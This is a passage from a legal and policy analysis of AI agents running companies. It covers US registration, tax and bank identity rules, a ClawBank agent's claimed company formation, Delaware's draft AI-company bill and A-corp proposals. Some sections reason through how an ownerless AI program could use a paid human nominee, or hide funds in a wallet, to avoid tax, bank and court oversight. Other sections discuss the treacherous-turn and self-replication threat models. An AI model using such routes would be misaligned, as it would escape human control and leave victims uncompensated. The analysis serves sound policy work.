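| State registration | Delaware requires a human contact, who need not own or control the company | Ana or an employee | Tom | An outsider would have to agree to be the contact |
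| Tax number | Yes, the person who controls the company and its money | Ana | Tom, if he really has that control | No truthful answer |
| First bank account | Yes, at least one person who manages the company | Ana | Tom, if he really manages it | No truthful answer |
| Continuing monitoring | Not for each payment, but the bank can ask questions at any time | Ana can answer | Tom must explain a business he does not run | Nobody can answer for the company |

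### State registration and the tax number

The buyer of a shelf company does not have to register it, because the formation agent has already done so. Registration reveals little about the owner. In Ohio, for example, neither signature needed to register an LLC has to come from an owner. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must sign the articles, and a statutory agent (the state's term for a registered agent) must accept the appointment in writing.

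The tax number is a more serious obstacle. To get an employer identification number (EIN), a company sends Form SS-4 to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The company must name a "responsible party", who has to be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) defines this as the person who ultimately owns or controls the company and has enough practical power to direct how its money is used. The applicant normally gives that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and the IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day.

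The law firm Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* explains that the IRS wants to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities", which have no living person the agency can contact. A company with no members or managers fits that description.

Nominees may not apply for an EIN or appear on the application form. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes a nominee as someone with limited authority to act for a company during its formation and little or no control over its assets. According to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, the person who signs the form must have authority to bind the company legally.

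Ana can complete the form truthfully even if her program types the answers, because she can take the money out of Saltmarsh whenever she likes.

Tom's position is less clear. When a nominee serves a hidden human, naming the nominee on the form is false because somebody else controls the money. Here the law recognises no owner behind Tom, so he may be the real owner. If he can withdraw the balance, the form may be accurate, but then the program keeps its money only as long as Tom allows it. If the program has blocked his access to the money, he is the kind of nominee the IRS excludes. It is therefore very hard to keep the program independent and still fill in the form accurately.

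Without members or managers, Saltmarsh would have nobody to name. It would also have a tax problem. An LLC with one member normally reports its income on that member's tax return, and one with two or more is normally taxed as a partnership, but the IRS instructions give no default for an LLC with no members. A company can choose to be taxed as a corporation, but somebody with authority has to sign the election. The single-member rule would also be awkward for Tom, because Saltmarsh's profits would appear on his own tax return.

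A shelf company may come with an EIN, but it must still notify the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes. The rule relies on self-reporting, so an outdated name could stay on file until a tax problem or an investigation drew attention to it.

### What a bank must ask

Compliance Alliance's *LLC Cheat Sheet* (2026) lists two federal rules that apply when a company opens its first account at a US bank. The first, 31 CFR 1020.220, requires the bank to identify its customer, which is the company itself, so Saltmarsh's certificate of formation and tax number provide much of what the bank needs. The second, 31 CFR 1010.230, requires the bank to identify the humans who own or control the company.

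Mulligan Funding's *Certification Regarding Beneficial Owner(s) and Controlling Person of Legal Entity Customers*, a lender's form, illustrates the second rule. The customer names each individual, "if any", who owns 25% or more of the company, and an individual with significant responsibility for managing it, such as a chief executive or managing member.

The words "if any" allow a company with no large shareholder to report no owner, but every company must name a human manager. A company run entirely by software could not honestly meet this requirement, whatever a court decided about its membership. Neither could two LLCs that owned each other and were run the same way. A bank that traced their ownership would find only the two companies, and it would still need the name of a human manager.

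For each of these people, the bank collects a full name, date of birth, home address and government ID number, according to U.S. Bank's *Why KYC* ("know your customer"). Banks can ask for more than the minimum. Chase's *You can open your LLC account online* asks for details of everyone who owns 10% or more of an LLC, and the bank may also ask for a scan of a government-issued ID.

US regulators relaxed the rule on beneficial owners in 2026. Banks previously had to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened a new account. Under an order that FinCEN issued on 13 February 2026, they must do so only in these circumstances:

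- when the company opens its first account with the bank
- when the bank learns facts that cast reasonable doubt on what it was told before
- when the bank's own risk procedures call for it

Banks can still choose to check beneficial ownership at every new account, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*.

The order makes a later change of owner easier to miss, though it would not help Saltmarsh open a first account without a human manager. If Ana sold Saltmarsh with its account still open, the bank would no longer automatically ask who owned the company when it requested a second account. This matters more now that the Treasury has permanently exempted US-formed companies from the federal ownership register, because the bank's file may be the only place outside the company where an investigator can find the owner's name.

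Banks' checks on companies can also fail. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes an $11 million scheme in which fraudsters changed or invented business registry records, then used them to open accounts at about 30 institutions. A state record is therefore weak proof of who is behind a company. Prosecutors could still charge the people involved, and eight of them pleaded guilty.

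### After the account opens

After accepting a customer, a bank must still watch for suspicious transactions, report them, and update its information about the customer where the risk justifies it. These duties don't require a human to approve each payment. If Saltmarsh receives small sums from potters and pays the same server bill every month, the bank may never contact anyone.

A sudden $90,000 transfer from abroad, however, might lead the bank to ask who sent it and what Saltmarsh had sold. Ana could look up the order and explain it, but Tom would know only what the program told him and might struggle if the bank phoned with further questions. If nobody gave a satisfactory answer, the bank could close the account.

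Some banks also object to software using accounts, even with the customer's permission. Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo have been restricting account access by other companies' AI agents, according to *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026). Ana might have to choose another bank or approve the payments herself.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced an account that AI agents can use to move money. It is a business account on which software can act within set permissions, and despite the headline, the software is not the bank's customer.

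Two industry leaders told a banking conference that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). This is a risk for ordinary customers, whose programs may make mistakes or pay a fake invoice. It also suggests that a bank that gets used to software running accounts may be slow to notice when the human owner has disappeared.

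A program can avoid banks by holding digital currency. Nearly 500,000 AI wallets were active on one payment system, x402, by early 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. Most of these wallets probably belong to people or firms trying out the technology. A program with only a wallet would struggle to pay taxes, rent or any supplier that wants dollars in a bank account.

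### Can software complete the identity check?

Meow, a San Francisco financial-technology company, lets AI agents apply for business accounts at its partner banks. Its April 2026 launch announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, listed "complete KYC" among the things an agent could do. This gave the impression that software could now prove its own identity to a bank.

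Meow's chief executive later explained in *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that the AI agent fills in the application and sends the human beneficial owner a link to verify their identity. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Another company, Plaid, checks the results and keeps this data from the AI provider. The human's part takes about five minutes, and Arvanaghi describes it as necessary "by design, not by limitation". Meow states elsewhere that customers can connect automated tools to an account only after a human has passed this check.

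The owner also decides how much the AI agent may do afterwards. By default it can read the account and prepare payments, but the owner has to approve each one. An owner who accepts the risk can let the AI agent pay people without approval. Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that Meow had since added company formation, so an AI agent can register an LLC in any US state during the same conversation.

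Ana could therefore spend five minutes proving her identity and then leave Saltmarsh's account to her program indefinitely. This is convenient for an honest owner, but it also means that a human may be needed only briefly. A selfie can confirm Tom's identity without showing that he runs Saltmarsh.

Meow does not let software attempt the check, so its process doesn't show whether software could pass. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail such checks, according to Rentier Digital's blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*. This is his opinion, and Coinbase sells a wallet for AI agents that works without a bank.

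In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy and sustain itself without human help. The best models of the time managed many of the tasks but struggled with identity checks. Models have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

A more capable agent would still face the legal problem. A program has no identity of its own to prove, so it would have to use a real person's details or invent somebody. Either way, the application would be fraudulent, and the bank could close the account whenever it found out.

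### Manfred and Aineko LLC

The best-known claim that an AI agent has obtained its own company comes from ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents. On 1 May 2026, it announced on X that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company without direct instruction. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio.

Manfred had also obtained an EIN, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to ClawBank. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes the founder, Justice Conder, as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation. Manfred's account on X posted, "I do not need permission to exist."

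In practice, Manfred probably did need a human's cooperation. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, argues that if ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party, Manfred was not the controller on record. If ClawBank named nobody who fitted the definition, the tax form was inaccurate. The bank account posed a similar problem, since the bank had to identify a human manager.

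Published accounts disagree about human involvement. BlockEden.xyz says no human signed the founding documents, while Rentier Digital says, without giving a source, that Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor". ClawBank said ownership and tax rules still applied "where required", but did not identify anyone.

Conder is the person most likely to have had a role in Aineko's paperwork, though this is unconfirmed. He developed ClawBank through Fraction Software, the Ohio firm he runs. Aineko's articles would be better evidence than any of these reports, because Ohio law requires them to carry a signature and name a statutory agent. Form SS-4 would identify the responsible party, but the IRS keeps such forms confidential.

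JBizNews reports that Manfred, in a manifesto published in April, claimed to have a bank account before it registered the Ohio company. If that is right, the account must originally have belonged to somebody else, and ClawBank's announcement makes the process sound more self-contained than it was.

BlockEden.xyz also suggests that Aineko could have trouble reporting its owner under the Corporate Transparency Act. Aineko did not have to report one, because the Treasury had exempted US-formed companies more than a year earlier.

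Manfred looks most like the version of Saltmarsh that Ana owns, because a known developer built it and a known company supplies the services it uses. If ClawBank's account is accurate, software can now do nearly all the paperwork for a new company. That is a real change, but it doesn't show that software could do this without a person or company backing it. Aineko was newly formed, so the case provides no evidence about buying a shelf company.

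ClawBank now offers company formation to other AI agents. Its customers' cases may show more than Manfred's about whether an agent without an owner can bank and contract through a company, particularly if a bank or tax official asks one of them who is in charge.

### Whose contract is it?

When Saltmarsh's program rents a server, the contract is between Saltmarsh and the server firm. Neither the program nor Ana is a party. The server firm mainly needs to know whether the program had authority to commit the company.

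American law treats a program as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Legislators have dealt with much of the uncertainty this creates about contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but the program's action must be legally attributable to the person or company it is supposed to bind.

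If Ana has told her program to rent servers, Saltmarsh has to pay for them even if she never saw the order. Tom, as the manager on record, can give the program the same authority, so a contract it makes while he stands in would probably bind the company too. If Saltmarsh had no members or managers, the program's authority could come only from the operating agreement. If a judge rejected that structure, the server firm might still recover its money from Saltmarsh's assets when the company was closed down.

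Under what lawyers call apparent authority, a business that deals with Saltmarsh does not have to investigate every order. If the program has rented servers for six months and Saltmarsh has paid every bill, the server firm can reasonably treat the next order as authorised, because Saltmarsh's own conduct has given the firm reason to.

Companies also cannot easily disown what their software tells customers. *Responsibility Gap* (2026), from the software firm Redwerk, describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a promise about bereavement fares. Air Canada was well known and had money to pay. A similar ruling against Saltmarsh would be worth less to a customer if the company's account were empty.

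Apparent authority has limits. If a program that normally rents servers offered to sell Saltmarsh's entire business, a careful buyer would ask for approval from a member or manager. A certificate of good standing shows that the company exists but not who may sign for it, so it would not replace that approval. A supplier worried about payment could ask for a deposit or a personal guarantee. Ana could give a guarantee, but Tom would be foolish to, and no one could give one for a company without people.

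ClawBank and Shodai, a company that makes software for managing agreements, announced that two incorporated AI agents had agreed to trade a logo in an early test of contracts between agents. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that the agents negotiated the price, deadline and acceptance terms, signed the contract through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked it to a program that tracks whether its terms are met.

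Conder said the deal was not scripted, but he had told the AI agents to find another legal entity and "buy or sell something". Both apparently used ClawBank's services. The deal supports the claim that software can negotiate and sign a simple contract. There was no reported dispute, so the deal did not test whether either company could make the other pay.

### When nobody answers a lawsuit or a tax bill

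Redwerk also asks whom a customer would serve with legal papers at a "zero human company". Usually the customer would serve the registered agent. If one of Saltmarsh's recipes ruined a studio's kiln, the studio could serve its claim on the registered agent in Delaware. If that agent had resigned, Delaware law lets the studio serve the Secretary of State instead.

Defending the claim would be harder. Companies generally have to appear in American courts through a lawyer, who would want to know which human could give instructions and approve a settlement. If nobody responded, the studio could win by default. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, won a default judgment in 2023 against Ooki DAO, an organisation whose members governed it through software. According to BlockEden.xyz, the case established that such an organisation could be liable as a "person" but gave it no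 right to act as one.

A judgment does not guarantee payment, but the studio could ask a court to order Saltmarsh's bank to hand over money from the account. The IRS could take unpaid tax from the same account. The program finds Saltmarsh useful because it has a bank account, but keeping money there exposes it to creditors. A creditor would find it much harder to collect from a program that held digital currency under a key nobody else knew.

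If the account were empty, a victim would look for a human to sue. Ana might have been negligent in setting up or supervising the program. Tom could be liable for his own false statements. If the company had no members or managers, the victim would probably sue the formation agent that had released it. A state can also cancel a company that stops paying its annual tax, though that would punish the company without compensating anyone.

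### How far could a nominee replace an owner?

Tom can supply a name, a face, a tax number and a signature. These may be enough to open an account, as they can be when a nominee works for a human launderer.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which a company's identity rating could be no higher than that of the people accountable for it and would also depend on whether they had validly delegated their authority. Even if Tom's passport were beyond doubt, Saltmarsh would get a low rating if nobody could show who had authorised the program. The approach is sensible, but Kurz offers it as a design for others to evaluate. A bank using it would still have to discover that Tom's answers about control were false.

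Tom could commit a crime by falsely presenting himself on Form SS-4 as the person in control, because applicants sign the form under penalty of perjury. Saltmarsh's profits would normally appear on his tax return, even if the program had spent the money on servers and kept no proper accounts. Investigators would also visit him first, and he might have only an email address to give prosecutors, whereas a nominee for a human client can give them the client's name.

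The program could not dismiss Tom or sue him if he took the money. Suppose it pays him $200 a month and the account holds $40,000. If he emptied the account, he would collect more than 16 years of fees at once. The program could keep the balance low, which would limit its business, or pay him more, which would reduce its profits.

The agent could hire somebody else if Tom left, but Saltmarsh would have to report a new responsible party to the IRS and tell the bank who now managed the company. Frequent changes would attract attention, as would one person standing in for dozens of companies, which is how GT Group's nominees in New Zealand were exposed. Most US states publish too little about LLCs for an outsider to spot that pattern, but a bank, a registered agent or a tax official would have a better chance.

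Investigators could also follow the program's payments to the firms that supply its servers and AI model. Those firms have payment records and can cut off service, so investigators might still be able to trace or stop the program even if they found Tom and learned little from him.

A nominee could plausibly keep a small business going for months or even years, especially if it paid its taxes and its customers never complained. The arrangement would become less stable as the business grew, because the bank would ask more questions about larger payments, more contracts would lead to more disputes, and a bigger balance would give Tom a stronger reason to take the money.

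## Should the law create companies run by AI or require a human behind each one?

Tom has to pretend to run Saltmarsh because the law does not let a program hold his post openly. Officials in Delaware and Argentina have proposed new kinds of company that would allow this. Opponents would rather require every company to have a human who is really in control.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

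AI agents already run a few small businesses as experiments. At Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Luna is not a legal person, so someone else has to owe the shop's debts and be party to its contracts.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a form of company managed by an AI agent, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions in pursuit of set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Each AIC would have exactly one member, which would choose the AI agent. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint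 another agent within 30 days.

An AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking, and would pay the state an annual tax of $1,000. The table compares it with an ordinary Delaware LLC.

| | Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One or more, of almost any kind | One human, or one Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC |
| Manager | Any legal person, or the members themselves | An AI agent |
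| Minimum capital | None | An amount set by the Secretary of State |
| Public certificate | Need not name members or state a purpose | Names the member, describes the business and states that an AI agent runs it |
| Records of decisions | Mostly up to the members | A signed record of every action by the AI agent or the member |

The draft rules out the ownerless designs that Bayern proposed for LLCs, at least in their simplest form. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, whatever its operating agreement provides, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. So an ownerless AI agent could run an AIC only if a person or company agreed to be its member.

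The member also keeps more power than supporters' descriptions suggest. Under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the bill would let AI agents do almost anything a business does, including file lawsuits.

### The argument for the bill

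*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that prohibition would fail because the technology is already good enough for AI agents to trade. A company would at least give people harmed by an AI agent somebody to sue, and its records would show what the agent had done. The paper warns that if the United States offers no lawful form, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

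John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme with industry. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the trial. Both so have an interest in its success. Patibanda-Sanchez told a state meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", which fits LoPucki's argument that states compete for registration fees.

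Their point about having somebody to sue is sound. The warning about offshore activity is less persuasive, because joining the trial is voluntary. A business that wants customers to trust its AI agent may well accept supervision, but one that wants to avoid the courts can still use an anonymous wallet or an ordinary LLC with a paid stand-in. The trial would mostly attract firms that expected to pass inspection, so we would learn little from its success about how criminals would use AICs.

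### How the trial would work

AICs would exist only within a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. The trial would last 30 months, and each company could test its idea for up to 24 months. A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the head of Delaware's AI Commission would also sit on it, along with two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the governor.

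Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and the public, plan how to end the test, and swear that they can shut the AI agent down. They could also ask for exemptions from particular state laws or licences. The committee could grant an exemption only if the agency that enforces the rule agreed, and criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. Nobody seems to know which exemptions companies will want. "We'll find out when people apply," Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that studied the idea, told Spotlight Delaware.

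Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to close if there were reasonable grounds to think its member was breaking the law or harming Delaware residents.

The draft permits tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, excluding individuals. Its supporters rarely mention this restriction. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell glaze recipes to a pottery company but not to a potter buying them for herself. The drafters may not have intended this, because the same chapter deals with consumer complaints. The restriction would keep the customers least able to judge the risk out of the experiment, but it would not help a neighbour whose workshop burned down because of a bad recipe.

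### When the member would have to pay

The member would have limited liability, but on stricter conditions than members of an LLC face. The member must contribute enough cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and add more whenever necessary. The AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than the official minimum, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or investments it can quickly sell.

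While an AIC has enough capital, the draft bars a claimant from arguing that it was merely the member's tool or agent. If its capital falls short, the claimant can make that argument but must still persuade a court. Adequate capital does not protect a member who used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" breach of the law. The draft's definition of "willful" includes conduct that the person should have known was illegal. A member is also liable for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

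Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that this protection seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Whether Baker is right depends on a conflict within the Delaware General Assembly draft. If an AIC with $30,000 sells a faulty kiln and a court orders it to pay $400,000, its liabilities will far exceed its assets. The member must then contribute more, and the draft lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the draft would require the member to cover the whole judgment and then restore the minimum capital.

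But another section provides that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", merely because it is the member. If the duty to add capital prevails over this section, AIC members would have much less protection than the members of an LLC. Baker's criticism is strong if this section prevails, because a company could give a risky job to software, take the profits and leave the victim to recover only what the AIC had. This is the most important financial question in the bill, and legislators should settle it before they vote.

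Other provisions in the draft would help claimants by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Otherwise, someone suing an AIC for fraud would have to prove what a program knew or meant, which might be impossible.

The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, argues that the AIC's duties to hold capital, keep records and warn customers do not settle whether a particular contract binds it. That is correct, but other provisions in the draft address much of the problem. They make the manager the AIC's legal agent, so the ordinary rules on authority apply, and they treat outsiders as knowing what is in the public certificate. An AIC registered to sell recipes might therefore be able to argue that a dealer who sold it a truck should have known the purchase was unauthorised. The newsletter also says the bill requires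 the AI agent's compliance system to prove its authority before a contract binds the company, but the June draft contains no such condition.

### Could the member be a shell company?

The draft would let a shell company with enough money be an AIC's member. Its general rules also allow a human member, but an AIC in the trial could not have one, because only companies and other entities can apply and the applicant has to become the member. So every AIC in the trial would have at least one other legal entity between it and any human owner.

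An applicant must be a Delaware entity and prove that it has adequate capital, which excludes an empty shell. It must also name a human contact and disclose any convictions, civil judgments and official investigations involving itself or its "key personnel". But it does not need staff or a trading history, and no clause requires it to name its own owners. The committee may ask for more information, including the owners' names, but it could also approve a company without knowing who owned it.

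Suppose Larch Row were a Delaware LLC and Ana put $100,000 into it. Tom could be both the contact during the application and the "member representative", a human the member appoints to act for it. The AIC's public certificate would name Larch Row, and the registered agent would have Tom's details. Ana's name might appear nowhere in the state's files. Larch Row would not have to report her to FinCEN either, because the Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States.

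Ana would be more likely to have to identify herself when the AIC applied for a bank account and a tax number. Both applications also require a human in charge, but an AIC is designed to have no human manager. Tom's title of member representative might satisfy a bank employee, but it wouldn't make him the manager. A state bill can't change these federal requirements, so an AIC could be valid in Delaware but still have trouble opening a bank account.

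A shell member also weakens the rules on capital. If Larch Row had spent its money by the time of the $400,000 judgment, the duty to contribute more would be worthless, and Larch Row's own limited liability would protect Ana. Requiring applicants to name the humans who own or control them, and to carry insurance, would address much of this problem.

The ban on one AIC owning another is also easy to get around. One AIC could own an ordinary LLC that was the member of a second AIC, and the second could own an LLC that was the member of the first. The committee could refuse this arrangement during the trial. The gap would matter more if the trial succeeded and Delaware opened the form to everyone, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes.

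### Secrecy and the inquiry in Congress

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, records that companies submit to the committee would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption would cover accident reports as well as trade secrets, which companies have a reasonable claim to protect. Officials could share the records with other agencies, including federal and foreign ones, and with grand juries. The public would see the certificate and, within six months of the end of the last test, a final report. Interim reports would be optional. Applicants could not challenge the committee's decisions in court, so outsiders would have few ways to find out whether it had been too strict or too lenient.

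Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that no legislator had yet introduced the draft bill. Spotlight Delaware expects one to do so in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need three-fifths of each chamber to pass instead of a simple majority.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October. According to TechSpot, he asked for documents about safety assessments and industry's part in the plan, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI programmes. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. In April, when the investor Mark Cuban suggested that a state should let people form companies using an AI agent and a digital currency, Meyer had replied "On it!" and posted a link to the project.

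### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government wants to go further and allow a "non-human corporation". Envisioning's *Non-Human Corporation* defines this as an organisation in which AI makes the decisions instead of humans, and which has limited liability and can own property and make contracts in its own name. The plan was still a proposal in June 2026.

Ordinary companies already have legal personality and limited liability. A non-human corporation would differ, as Weeks explains in *An AI for a CEO*, in having no human board in charge. Weeks describes software that would hire and dismiss staff, invest the company's money and manage its supplies without human intervention. Such a corporation could still have human owners, since people can own a company and collect its profits without running it. If Argentina required named human owners, its corporation would resemble Delaware's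 AIC. Otherwise, an ownerless AI agent could openly obtain what Bayern's designs offer only under a disputed reading of American law.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has objected to the plan. *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), an opinion column in the Irish Times, agrees with him, arguing that AI systems have no moral sense but are increasingly good at manipulating systems in their own favour. The people who run a company can refuse to do something cruel or report it to the police, even if the company itself has no moral sense. This protection would disappear if no human took part in the decision.

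Argentine law would not determine what other countries allow. A non-human corporation would still have to name a human manager to open an American bank account. Registration in Argentina would be most useful for business inside the country, or with foreign customers who paid in digital currency.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI would run but humans would have to own. They designed it mainly to establish who is responsible for an AI agent's actions.

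They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. You let an AI assistant speed up your home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself and brings in AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells you that your network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change. The police need to know which human was behind each agent. They also need to know whether the copies acted as one agent or many, because a penalty aimed at the wrong one will not deter the agent that caused the harm.

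An A-corp would own property, make contracts and appear in court like any other company. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and nothing done without that certificate would legally count as an act of the company. The manager could give other AI agents narrower permissions, such as a right to rent servers for up to $500 a month. A supplier could check the certificate before accepting an order, instead of judging from the company's past behaviour whether the software had authority.

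*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares this with the origin of the corporation, which gave large groups of people a registered name and identifiable assets so that others could sue them. It proposes a registry of A-corps and would make participation compulsory, on the view that voluntary adoption will not be enough. Participation would have to be compulsory to affect criminals, because an AI agent that breaks into a network has no reason to attach a certificate. The system would therefore work only if banks, server firms and other suppliers refused to deal with AI agents that had no certificate.

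Other proposals would register AI systems without creating a new kind of company. Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest giving AI systems identifiers that the people dealing with them could check. Arbel and colleagues think such schemes could connect an AI agent to a human but could not show whether two AI agents were pursuing the same goals.

A certificate proves that whoever acted had access to the company's digital key, but not that the access was legitimate. It also doesn't show whether the registered owner is a paid stand-in. If Tom were paid to register as the owner of an A-corp, every contract it signed would lead investigators to Tom rather than to whoever was behind him.

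### Would an A-corp obey the law?

The case for A-corps depends partly on incentives. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would hold them through its A-corp. If the A-corp had to pay damages for harming someone, the agent would have less to spend on its goals. A capable agent would therefore take precautions, even if it did not care about the law or the victim.

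Suppose that an AI manager could save $20,000 by skipping a safety test, with a 50% chance of causing an accident that costs the victim $60,000. If the A-corp has $100,000, the expected cost of skipping the test is $30,000, so the manager should pay for it. But if the A-corp has only $10,000, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost falls to $5,000 and skipping the test looks worthwhile. Liability works as an incentive only when a company has enough to lose, which is a good argument for capital requirements like Delaware's. It also fails if the AI agent can move the money to a wallet that creditors can't reach.

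Arbel and colleagues add that competition would make A-corps more coherent. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI agent with different goals could lose the company's money, so careless A-corps would tend to fail. The survivors would behave like stable actors that respond to legal penalties. This is plausible over a long period, but many people could suffer losses before the careless companies failed. Competition would also favour companies that broke the law profitably and avoided detection, as it sometimes does among companies run by humans.

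One objection Arbel and colleagues address is that their article treats software too much like a person. They answer that their argument is practical and does not depend on AI systems being conscious. An AI agent only has to pursue goals and change its behaviour when a penalty gets in the way. This is a good answer if real AI agents do this consistently.

They also consider a possible "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Damages are a weak deterrent against such a system, because it may obey only while it expects to lose a confrontation. A long record of paying its bills would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

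Another objection is that A-corps could become so rich that humans gradually lose control of the economy. Human ownership offers some protection, since the profits legally belong to people. It offers less if the owners cannot follow what their companies are doing, or if they leave every decision to software because their competitors do.

### Requiring a human in real control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose companies run by AI, which they call M-corps. A court can fine such a company, but it cannot send the software to prison. Enforcement against one company may also fail because copies of the software can carry on elsewhere.

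Arbel and colleagues would reply that losing money is a real penalty for an AI agent that needs money. Both arguments can be right in different cases. Taking a company's assets defeats an AI agent's goal if the goal is to make that company succeed, but closing one company barely hinders that goal if copies of the agent are working towards it through 50 companies. Delaware's draft covers part of this problem by requiring applicants to be able to shut their AI agent down, but it doesn't bar the software behind a failed AIC from managing another.

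Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human who really controls it. They leave open how to stop people from taking money to fill that role. The history of nominee directors suggests this would be the hardest part. GT Group found a cook who would sign company papers for $15 a set, and Mossack Fonseca put one clerk on the boards of more than 10,000 companies. Britain already requires a human director and checks that person's identity, yet its registry still has to look for front directors.

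A human-control rule would therefore need a test of control beyond a name and a passport. A regulator could ask whether the person can stop the software, withdraw the company's money and cancel a contract, and whether they understand the business well enough to explain a large payment. Ana would pass this test for Saltmarsh, but Tom would fail it if the program had locked him out of the accounts.

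If Tom did have those powers, he would satisfy the rule, even if he normally followed all the program's instructions. The rule would still help, because he could shut the business down when the police called or when he learned that it was hurting people. He could also take the money, so requiring real control makes a stand-in much more dangerous to an ownerless AI agent, even when the rule can't make him attentive.

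Regulators would also have to find the stand-ins who lacked these powers. A limit on how many companies one person could control would catch people like Mossack Fonseca's clerk, but not hundreds of strangers who each lent their name to a single company. An AI agent could presumably recruit such strangers through social media, as criminals did in Northern Ireland. As with nominees for human clients, penalizing formation agents that repeatedly registered such companies would probably work better than penalizing the stand-ins.

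The rule would be awkward for some honest companies. If two energy firms each own half of a wind farm, no one person controls it, and a large group may have one executive on the boards of dozens of subsidiaries. Legislators could accept a board or a responsible officer in such cases. Dishonest companies could falsely claim any exception, but a rule without exceptions would probably lead large groups to appoint more nominees just to satisfy it.

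### State bans on AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals and features of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024.

These laws would stop a court from declaring that Saltmarsh's program could own a bank account, but Saltmarsh could probably still own one and let the program use it, because the company is the legal person. A ban on AI personhood therefore does little to stop software from running a company, whether or not the company has a human owner.

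The same reasoning would probably protect an AIC that did business in Utah, since the AIC would be a Delaware company and not an AI system. The Delaware General Assembly draft could cause some confusion because it extends "person" to cover an AI agent when it refers to an AIC's manager. But that definition applies only within the chapter on AICs and does not give the AI agent property or rights of its own.

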